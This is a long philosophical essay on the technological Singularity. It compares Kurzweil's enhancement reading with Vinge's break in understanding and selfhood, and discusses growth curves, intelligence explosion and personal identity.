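# The technological Singularity as enhancement of human life or as a break in understanding and selfhood

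## The Singularity and the two ways of reading it

The technological Singularity is the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive change. That intelligence might belong to machines, or to people whose abilities technology has raised far above the present range. Writers who expect such a point disagree about its date, its speed and what it would mean for the people who live through it. On the enhancement reading, the Singularity extends human abilities, and life remains recognisably human. On the discontinuity reading, it is a break after which people could no longer understand the world around them, or would no longer be the same people.

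### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" first appears in connection with technological progress in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend of twenty-five years and one of the founders of game theory and computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

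This sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, and it does not mention machine intelligence. It directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. Ulam did not specify what about human affairs could not continue, so the sentence could describe a break in what people can understand, a break in what they are, or just the end of a way of life.

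In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) brought superhuman intelligence into the history of the Singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

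The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity* why this would be an explosion rather than a single jump in intelligence. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on, as long as each machine uses this ability.

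Good thought that a theory about groups of cells in the brain would partly explain how the first ultraintelligent machine behaved. But he expected other machines to create its successors, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "Singularity" in its present sense in a 1983 magazine article. His best-known statement of the idea, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" and treats superhuman minds, rather than fast progress, as its essence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which sets the date at about 2045 and expects people to merge with their technology. Kurzweil is the leading advocate of enhancement, but he also wrote of a "rupture in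 the fabric of human history".

### What the accounts have in common

Authors had used the word in so many ways that critics doubted whether it stood for one idea. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy*, after several years of conferences and editing, that it did. In his view, all careful accounts share three elements. The first is acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity such as computing power per dollar or economic output. The second is superintelligence, a mind so far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field that an IQ score would no longer measure anything. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in human history.

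The formula is not fully settled. Eden, Moor and colleagues named only acceleration and discontinuity in an earlier overview in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012); Eden later explained that they had taken superintelligence to be implied. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, builds on the 2012 version and works with a quantity, its accelerated growth and a resulting discontinuity. This formulation involves superintelligence only if the quantity is intelligence.

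Most of the philosophical dispute concerns discontinuity. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that they amount to a break, because on a cosmic scale the arrival of greater minds need not matter more than earlier rises in complexity. Those who do expect a break tend to compare it to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that no light escapes, so nobody outside can observe what happens inside. Eden and colleagues apply this idea to human affairs, describing a barrier beyond which events "cannot be predicted or understood", though prediction and understanding can fail separately.

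The mathematical sense of singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time, plays a smaller part than the name suggests. In Chalmers's example, machine researchers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). The laws of physics rule this out, and Chalmers treats Good's intelligence explosion, with or without infinite speed, as the core meaning of the term.

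The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was less inclined than Eden to look for common ground. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he divided the field into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim in each.

The school of accelerating change, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, observes that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely.

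The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky identified with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than humans would make the future different in kind. In its strong form, the claim is that nobody can know what such a mind would do without being equally intelligent, just as nobody could know the chess computer Deep Blue's next move without playing at its level. The future would then be absolutely unpredictable.

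The intelligence-explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky himself belong, begins with a loop in which intelligence produces technology and technology can raise intelligence. Its strong claim is that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky complained that people mixed these positions together. The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing curves to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will be predictable and will not speed the curves up. His division helps with the question of understanding, since a smooth, datable curve fits the enhancement reading and an event horizon fits a break. It does not help with selfhood, because none of the six claims concerns whether anyone would still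 be the same person afterwards.

Whether the Singularity has arrived depends heavily on how it is defined, as recent announcements show. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Anthropic co-founder Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that it had begun, by which he meant that AI was speeding up science to a pace people would find hard to match (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). In December Altman said humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), who reported the remark in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, pointed out that the term has no agreed threshold. The question here is what the Singularity would mean, not when it will come.

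### Separate machines or amplified people

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the brain directly. Writers usually reduce these to two routes. One is to build a separate artificial intelligence, and the other is intelligence amplification, which means improving people or joining them to machines. Amplification could lead to posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far outside the human range.

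Eden observes that authors usually present the AI route as a threat and the amplification route as a triumph. Vinge's change of mind about amplification is a reason not to conclude that separate AI brings the break and amplification brings the enhancement. He had hoped that amplification would be the safer route, because people would take part in what followed. He gave up that hope, partly because amplified humans would carry an evolutionary inheritance of deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

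Amplification may also leave nothing biological. Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. They might replace the brain part by part, or scan it and load the result into a computer. Both are forms of uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer.

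Each route raises concerns about a different break. A separate AI can leave every human being unchanged, so the concern is a break in understanding, because people may be unable to follow the new minds. Amplification might reduce that risk by raising people to the level of the new minds, but it does so by changing them, which raises the question of whether they would still be the same people.

### Predicting, knowing and understanding

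A break in understanding exists when unenhanced people cannot grasp what greater minds know or do, even when someone explains it to them. Being surprised by greater minds, or thinking more slowly than they do, is not enough.

Prediction and understanding can each occur without the other. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from cycles in their records, without knowing that the Earth's shadow causes them. A physicist understands why a tumbling die lands as it does but cannot predict which face will come up. So an argument that nobody could foresee a superintelligence's acts does not show that nobody could understand them afterwards, and correctly forecasting those acts would not show that anyone understood them.

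Knowing that something is true is different from understanding why. A pupil can know that the square root of two is not a fraction because a reliable teacher told her. She understands why when she can follow the proof. If it were a fraction in its lowest terms, the numerator and denominator would both have to be even, so the fraction would not be in its lowest terms. She can then adapt the reasoning to other numbers, which she could not do from the teacher's word alone. People could come to depend on greater minds as the pupil depends on her teacher before she follows the proof. They would learn a great many truths on trust without understanding any more than before.

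### Being the same and being similar

A break in selfhood can take two forms. Enhanced beings may not be the same people as the humans they came from, or the idea of a single bounded self may no longer apply to them.

The first form depends on an ambiguity in the word "same". Two copies of a novel from one printing are the same in that they are alike, though they are separate objects. An oak is the same tree as the sapling it grew from, even though it looks nothing like it. Philosophers call this second kind of sameness numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual over time. Chalmers asks whether "human identity can survive the enhancing of our cognitive systems". Numerical identity is the sense that matters to someone deciding whether to undergo the procedure, because a close likeness would be little comfort if they did not survive.

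Numerical identity also differs from similarity in that if A is the same individual as both B and C, then B and C are the same individual. Two perfect copies of a mind therefore cannot both be numerically identical with the original, however closely they resemble it. Similarity comes in degrees, as does what the philosopher Derek Parfit called psychological connectedness, the direct links of memory, intention and character between a person at one time and at another.

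A dramatic change in someone is therefore not in itself a break of this kind. A child of four and the woman of eighty she becomes share few beliefs and almost no tastes, yet most people consider them the same person. Someone who argues that posthumans would be unrecognisable has so far argued only that they would be different.

The other form of the break is more fundamental, because it removes the individuals whose identity is in question. If minds could merge and divide as a task required, there might be no fact about how many selves were present, and so no definite question about which one was the original.

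### Four combinations

Understanding and selfhood can each hold or break, which gives four possible outcomes, each with an example. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) describes the outcome in which neither breaks. In its picture of the 2030s, people still love their families and swim in lakes, and experts who adopt the new tools still outperform novices.

| | Selfhood holds | Selfhood breaks |
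|---|---|---|
| **Understanding holds** | Altman expects family life, play and human expertise to go on, with far more powerful tools. | A computer runs several copies of one scanned brain at high speed. They think human thoughts, which others can follow, but no copy has a better claim than the rest to be the original person. |
| **Understanding breaks** | Unaltered people live among the "benevolent gods" that Vinge imagines, in a universe they never really understand. | Minds beyond human comprehension copy and merge pieces of themselves, as Vinge expects of the strongest superhuman intelligence. |

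Only the top left cell fully matches the enhancement reading. Altman no longer treats that reading as assured. In the December 2026 interview that Sanders reported, he called for limits on how far AI may exceed people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

The scanned copies, the least familiar case, belong to a Singularity because of their speed, even if their thoughts remain human. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that only runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality. A weakly superhuman mind could do centuries of work in a year and drive change far faster than people do. But a person with enough time could have thought of each piece of that work, and could follow an explanation of it.

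## Kurzweil's case for enhancement

Ray Kurzweil has argued at greater length than any other writer that human understanding and selfhood will both survive the Singularity. He holds that technology grows exponentially and that people will merge with it, so that its growth becomes their own and the resulting world is "still human".

### From cheaper computing to merged minds

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes it as a built-in acceleration of evolution, which began with biology and continues through technology. The six epochs are physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the previous one to create the next. The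 Singularity begins with the fifth epoch.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil narrows the law to a claim that is easier to test, that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as it had in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. In 2005 he had put the doubling time for information technologies at about a year and expected the rate of growth to rise. Even without that rise, doubling every year would have given a factor of about 262,000 over the same period. The two figures may not be quite comparable, since the 2005 estimate also covered speed, capacity and bandwidth. Still, they suggest steady exponential growth rather than the rising rate he had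 forecast.

The next step is to merge human intelligence with machines. A skull has room for about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, and signals in the brain travel at about a hundred metres per second, three million times slower than signals in a machine. Kurzweil concludes that biological intelligence has a more or less fixed capacity. In 2005 he expected nanobots, robots small enough to pass through the brain's capillaries, to increase that capacity. In his 2024 book, he predicts that brain–computer interfaces will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, which handle abstract thought, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

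Suppose an implant starts with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubles every year. It matches the brain after ten years and has a thousand times the brain's capacity after twenty. By then the brain supplies about 0.1 per cent of the total. Kurzweil accepts that the nonbiological part will predominate, but he does not regard this as a takeover because he thinks AI will have become "an extension of ourselves".

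The argument is weakest at this point, because the new powers belong to the person who merged only if that person still exists after the merger. In an essay he republished in *celebrating* (2020), Kurzweil himself reasons that gradual replacement "means the end of me" and leaves the puzzle open.

### A rupture for people who stay as they are

Kurzweil argues that the Singularity will look like a rupture only to unenhanced humans, though some of his best-known sentences seem to describe a real break. *The Six Epochs* opens by defining the Singularity as a period in which technology will irreversibly transform human life. Before mid-century, he writes, growth will be so steep that its effects "will appear to rupture the fabric of human history". He then adds, "That, at least, will be the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity." Later in the chapter he says that mathematically there is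 "no discontinuity, no rupture". The break appears only from "our currently limited framework", and he stresses "currently" because he expects people to become smarter as they merge with their technology.

So whether the Singularity is a rupture depends on whether one has been enhanced. Kurzweil's reply works for enhanced people, who could still understand what was happening. He concedes a good deal to the discontinuity reading about everyone else, since he says machine intelligence will improve itself in a cycle "that unaided human intelligence will not be able to follow". But "follow" might just mean keep pace, and falling behind would not in itself be a break in understanding.

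An invented conversation at the end of the chapter suggests that Kurzweil means more than pace. Molly, from 2004, fears that George, a machine intelligence from 2048, will keep her happy and uninformed. George replies that she will be able to grasp what he is doing if she really wants to. "What, by becoming . . .", she begins, and Ray supplies the word "Enhanced?" When she asks what happens if she stays as she is, George promises to be devoted to her, but not that she will understand him.

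### Looking past the event horizon

Kurzweil also compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, but he does not conclude that what follows is unknowable. He grants that people today cannot "make complete sense of what lies beyond", but calls the attempt "difficult, although not impossible". In the book's *Epilogue* he gives two reasons. Physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes by reasoning, without going there. Black holes also give off Hawking radiation, escaping particles that physicists now think carry coded information about the interior.

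The comparison shows that we can sometimes reason about what we cannot see, but not that we can reason well about the Singularity. Physicists reason about the interior of a black hole with general relativity, a theory they have tested extensively outside black holes. Kurzweil has no comparable theory of greater minds. His growth curves can support a claim about how much computing a later civilisation will do, but they give little guidance about what it will think. His own figures imply a wide gap between us and that civilisation, with a human brain performing 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second and the civilisation of 2099 performing 10⁶⁰.

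Kurzweil's answer in 2005 relied on what unenhanced people could work out, but by 2024 he was relying on people becoming enhanced. He now calls the singularity a metaphor for "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" with present intelligence, and adds that as the shift happens, "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt".

The newer answer depends on comprehension growing as fast as the things people have to comprehend, which may not happen even if both grow exponentially. If the world's complexity doubles every twelve months and people's capacity to understand it doubles every sixteen, the ratio of complexity to comprehension will be 8 times its starting value after twelve years and 1,024 times after forty. Everyone in this example becomes vastly more intelligent but understands a smaller share of the world than before.

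### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Kurzweil's claim that there is no rupture in the mathematics can be tested with the formula for exponential growth, x(t) = x₀·2^(t/d), where x₀ is the starting amount and d is the doubling time. If x₀ is 1 and d is one year, x reaches 1,024 after ten years, about a million after twenty and about a trillion after forty. x becomes very large but is finite on every date.

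An exponential curve has no special point, although Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. On a graph, the knee appears about three doublings before the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. If the graph covers ten yearly doublings, the curve seems to turn upwards around year 7, at an eighth of its final height. If it covers twenty, the curve looks flat at year 7 and seems to turn upwards around year 17.

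The writer Kevin Kelly based an objection on this in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay on his blog The Technium. Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a graph in 1800, it would have shown the Singularity arriving in 1800, because the near-vertical part of the curve is an illusion that moves with the observer. He reposted the essay twenty years later with his opinion unchanged.

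Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepts that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argues that its effects differ from one stage to another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the same number of doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world.

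This is a good reply, but it means that the curve alone does not determine the special moment. Network growth became important when the number of nodes became large relative to the number of people, and computing power becomes important when it is large relative to a human brain. The date of the Singularity therefore depends on human capacities as well as on technology. This fits Kurzweil's view that the rupture exists only from the standpoint of people who have not changed.

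Hyperbolic growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx², so when x doubles, its rate of growth quadruples. Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls at the constant rate k, so it reaches zero at some time T, and the solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)). If x starts at 1 and k is 0.025 per year, T is 40 years. The table compares this curve with an exponential that also starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 20.

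| Year | Exponential growth, doubling every 20 years | Hyperbolic growth, k = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 35 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 39.9 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 40 | 4 | no finite value |

For the first twenty years, an observer could easily mistake one curve for the other. The hyperbolic curve then doubles in ten years, five, two and a half and so on, so all its doublings fit into forty years, as in Chalmers's example of machine researchers who keep speeding up. Year 40 is special on every graph of this curve, so Kelly's objection does not apply. But nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation must stop being true before year 40.

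The roboticist Hans Moravec showed how exponential growth could become hyperbolic. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that each equal addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. While a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, W rises linearly and V grows exponentially. If computers alone produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. By the chain rule, dV/dt = V·dW/dt = V², which is the hyperbolic equation with k equal to 1. Replacing human researchers with machines is therefore enough to make speed infinite in a finite time, provided that equal additions to knowledge keep multiplying speed by the same factor.

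### Which curve Kurzweil's text supports

Kurzweil expects machines to take over research in just this way, yet he always says that growth will stay finite. In the *Epilogue* he puts the universe's capacity at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, and in 2024 he writes that "exponential growth does not imply infinity". According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), a blog post on the mathematics of such growth, he derived hyperbolic formulas in the appendix to the 2005 book but dismissed them, finding it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of finite resources.

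Kurzweil's faster variant, "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, also remains finite at every point in time. For example, the function 2^(2^(t/10)), with t in years, starts at 2, passes 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at ten-year intervals, and reaches about 4.3 billion after fifty years.

Some of his illustrations suggest otherwise. He explains the word "singularity" with a graph of y = 1/x, which is a hyperbola. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" uses logarithmic scales to plot the time between each milestone in evolution or technology and the next against how long ago the earlier one occurred. The step from the origin of life to cells with nuclei took two billion years, and the step from the personal computer to the World Wide Web took fourteen years. In each case the gap is roughly half the time between the earlier event and the present. If that pattern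 continued, infinitely many milestones would occur before the day Kurzweil drew the chart.

Kelly reports that the blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart's line and found that the Singularity should already have arrived. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the charts show only that change has accelerated. The apparent Singularity comes from measuring time backwards from the present, so anyone drawing the chart in another century would find it in that century. Kurzweil was therefore right to give up the stronger reading, but without it the chart gives no evidence of when the Singularity will happen.

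The historian Michael Bess found a similar problem in Kurzweil's prose. Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century's achievements amounted to twenty years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess objects that this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd" if taken literally. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years (14 + 7 + 3.5 + …), and progress would become infinite in 2028.

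Kurzweil's stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which is milder than hyperbolic growth. Successive blocks of progress, each equal to twenty years at the initial rate, would then take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. These intervals shrink too slowly for their sum to have a limit, so progress never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's text therefore supports exponential growth, possibly doubly exponential, and its few hints of hyperbolic growth are loose illustrations.

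Vinge also rejected the idea of infinite growth. He wrote in 1998 that he "certainly did not mean" a growth rate that goes to infinity, and called that suggestion probably the greatest weakness of the word "Singularity". *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, nonetheless describes him as adopting a mathematical term for such a growth rate.

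### Whether the growth would continue

Even finite growth can be too much to expect. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and published replies from thirteen of them. Two of the objections, one of them Hanson's own, also bear on Kurzweil, who expects enhanced scientists to use their intelligence to become still more intelligent. He writes that once they are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, they will make a century of progress in an hour.

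Hanson asked readers to imagine an engineer working to make itself one per cent smarter. If the first improvement takes a year, the second takes a year divided by 1.01, the third a year divided by 1.01², and so on. Infinitely many improvements then fit into 101 years. The calculation assumes that each improvement is as hard as the first. Hanson rejected this assumption because people make the easiest improvements first.

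He gave several examples of progress that slows or fails to accelerate. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so further years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise did not accelerate. Computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the design problems had also become harder.

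The form of growth depends on how quickly improvements become harder. If the next improvement becomes harder in proportion to x, one factor of x cancels from dx/dt = kx², leaving dx/dt = kx, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the difficulty rises with the square of x, both factors cancel and growth is linear. Intelligence is improving itself in all three cases, so self-improvement alone does not produce an explosion.

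Hanson's evidence is limited because his students, factory workers and engineers could not redesign their own brains, although the engineers had better tools. A system that changes its own design might find easy improvements that no learner has ever had. More recent evidence partly supports Hanson, though. Altman wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Altman still thought investment would continue, because he expected the value of each gain to rise even faster than its cost.

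Kurzweil answers that new methods replace exhausted ones. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, and vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Each new method brought its own easy improvements, so the overall curve kept rising while each technology levelled off. This impressive record goes back well before Moore's law. It gives a reason to expect another replacement but doesn't show that one must exist. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil allowed that extending a trend is legitimate only if the methods behind it "will not saturate".

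Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, doubted forecasters' choice of curve. He wrote that "we pay most attention to the parameters that are just about to peak", a sentence Vinge quoted back to him. According to Chislenko, forecasters first watched the population explosion, which for some time did follow a hyperbolic law. When it slowed, they turned to energy consumption, then to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. Each time, he wrote, all of history looked like preparation for whichever quantity was rising most steeply. He and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

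Vinge agreed that this happens, but thought computing was a special case because it is plausibly linked to superhuman intelligence. This is a strong reply, since nobody had supposed that more people or more energy would produce a greater mind. But it also means that rapid growth in computing power matters to the case only as far as computing power turns into intelligence.

### The gentle version

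In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman finds reassurance mainly in the smoothness of progress. The essay begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but Altman adds that it has so far been less strange than one might expect. Progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but it is "one smooth curve". Wonders become routine, and people then expect them. AI is already helping people build better AI, though it does not yet rewrite its own code unaided. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

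This accurately describes exponential growth. At any date, ten more doublings will multiply the quantity by 1,024, and ten doublings earlier it was less than a thousandth of its present size. Future growth therefore always looks steep and past growth nearly flat.

But smooth progress can also be fast. A quantity that doubles every hour follows as smooth a curve as one that doubles every century. Altman imagines AI doing ten years' research in a month, 120 times the present pace, and says only that the rate of progress would then be "quite different". Whether such a change feels gentle depends on how quickly people can adapt, which the shape of the curve doesn't show.

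The black-hole comparison has the same gap. According to general relativity, a traveller who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing unusual on crossing the horizon but can no longer get out. An uneventful crossing is what one should expect, and it is no evidence about the rest of the journey.

Altman also drops a premise that Kurzweil needs, that the growth of AI is people's own growth. In Altman's version, only some people "plug in" to high-bandwidth links with computers. Many others live much as before and must keep up with AI by adapting. To show that they can, Altman points to the new jobs that followed the industrial revolution and to the medieval farmer who would think most modern jobs fake. Both examples concern work and wants, and in both, people adapted to technology that came from human minds and that other people could explain, not to minds they could not understand.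 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies more bluntly in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that "the default is for everything to be not fine".

Kelly had agreed in 2006 that people living through a great transition would find it smooth, but he drew a different lesson. He imagined cavemen sitting round a fire. One announces that they are all talking, and the others have no idea what he means. Language changed what human beings were, yet no generation would have noticed the change. Small steps can add up to a large change, just as a spectrum passes from red to blue without a visible boundary. Gradual change may rule out a sudden break, but it does not show that the people at the end are still human in any sense that matters to the people at the start.

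### What "still human" means

Kurzweil anticipates the question of what will remain human once the distinction between human and machine has gone. His answer is "simply this quality": humans are the species that inherently seeks to go beyond its present physical and mental limits. He also writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", and he openly redefines the word "human" by saying that people's understanding of it will move beyond its biological origins.

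Kurzweil's criterion for being human picks out the wrong things, although redefining a term can be reasonable, as when astronomers changed the meaning of "planet" after learning more about the solar system. An AI that engineers built from scratch and that never merged with anyone would count as human if it worked to extend its own powers, even if it had replaced every living person. Molly, who would rather stay as she is, fits the criterion less well than George does. Calling the future "still human" therefore cannot reassure anyone who wonders whether people will survive the Singularity, because the phrase could be true of a world without people.

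Kurzweil's second criterion is descent. He argues that the coming intelligence will be human because it grows out of human civilisation and its designs derive from the brain. Descent is a real connection, but it is too weak to support his conclusion. Children descend from their parents without being the same people, and a machine could descend from human work without sharing anything its makers valued.

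Kurzweil's claim that humans are central relies on the same connection. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould observed that the great scientific revolutions each removed humanity from some pedestal. In the *Epilogue*, Kurzweil answers that "we are central, after all". He argues that the ability to model the world in the mind, together with a working thumb, let humans start technological evolution, and that its acceleration will continue "until the entire universe is at our fingertips".

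Kurzweil's claim that humans are central does not contradict Copernicus or Darwin, because it is about causes. Humans are central because they link biological evolution to what comes after it, provided that no species elsewhere has done the same. Gutenberg is central to the history of printed books in this sense, although he did not write them. Kurzweil claims more with the phrase "our fingertips", which makes humans the owners of the result as well as its cause. That follows only if the intelligence that fills the universe is still "us", which is the point in dispute.

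Kurzweil predicts that future machines will match and then exceed "the best of human traits", including emotional and moral intelligence. This part of his case does not depend on definitions. If the machines did so, and the people who merged with them kept their attachments and purposes, there would be substantial reasons to call the outcome an enhancement. But a chart of computations per dollar cannot establish this prediction, because it concerns what the new minds will be like.

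In *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the 2024 book in The New Republic, the reviewer reads Kurzweil as presenting transhumanism, the project of using technology to pass beyond human biological limits, as the "fullest flowering" of humanism. Kurzweil writes that with their brains backed up, "humans can be truly responsible for who we are". The reviewer calls self-fulfilment through silicon and the cloud "the antithesis of humanism as we know it", because the humanist tradition has mostly criticised machine logic. That is a fair point about the tradition, but it does not settle whether enhanced people would be human, since a tradition can be wrong about what it values.

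The philosopher Anna Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, argues that technological progress "amplifies computation without necessarily generating meaning". In her view, things have meaning for a living body because it can be hurt and will die, so a being without those limits could process information forever without anything mattering to it. She treats mortality as essential to human life, much as Kurzweil treats the urge to exceed limits. He could reply that people would still care about their friends and their work without the prospect of death.

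Kurzweil has a harder time answering her question of whether separate people will persist if minds merge in a network. The problem also appears in his own *The Six Epochs*, where he writes that a million machines could join together to become one and then separate again. He adds that "Humans call this falling in love", but two people who fall in love remain separate people and can still tell themselves apart.

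## Vinge's case for a break

Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, that merging minds would undermine the idea of a self. This was years before Kurzweil compared such merging to falling in love. The essay is better known for its argument that people could not understand a world shaped by greater minds. The two arguments rest on different premises, and the one about the self is better supported.

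### The 1983 forerunner

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. In January 1983 he published a short piece in *Omni* magazine, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". In its central passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole, and the world will move "far beyond our understanding".

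General relativity still works at a black hole's event horizon, which blocks observation, but at the centre it predicts infinite curvature and stops giving usable answers. Kurzweil replies that physicists can reason about what they cannot see. That reasoning needs a theory that still holds, so his reply fails if the Singularity is compared to the centre rather than the horizon. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained the word "Singularity" in much the same way, as a place "where the rules profoundly change".

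But a theory that fails can be replaced. Physicists hope that a quantum theory of gravity will describe the centre of a black hole, and people might likewise find new ways to think about minds that don't fit their old models. The singularity metaphor therefore suggests that our present understanding would fail, but not that the break would be permanent.

### Humans among the animals

In the 1993 essay, Vinge begins his argument with evolution. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection allows, so "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, for example working out that thin ice will break without sending anyone across it. Vinge says this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Greater minds would run such simulations faster still, and he concludes that their era would differ from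 the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.

Vinge's conclusion goes further than his argument supports. In his account, humans differ from other animals because they can imagine an outcome instead of living through it, and greater minds would differ from humans only in doing this faster. Such minds could leave people far behind, but people could still follow their results by working slowly through the same reasoning, which animals could never do with human results.

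Vinge also uses the comparison against Good, who had hoped for a docile machine. Vinge writes that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This argument concerns control rather than understanding, since people can understand a tyrant well without controlling him.

When Vinge asks what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, he again turns to the rise of humankind as an analogy and admits, "I have only analogies to point to". He was less guarded in a mid-1990s Wired interview, which Kelly (2010) posted as *Singular Visionary*, where he said that things beyond the Singularity are "completely unknowable". The comparison with animals helps a reader imagine a break in understanding, but it gives little reason to expect one.

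### The opaque wall

Vinge also draws evidence from his own trade, "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out in detail what technology may do. He says these writers increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Even empires spanning a few planets seemed to belong to posthumans.

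Authors found ways to write about the far future despite the Singularity. In the Omni piece, Vinge wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), as SF Encyclopedia describes it, uses suspended animation to skip over the period when the Singularity seems to have happened. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he divided the galaxy into zones that limit how far technology can advance. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that other authors keep superhuman minds offstage so they can still write about "human-size characters".

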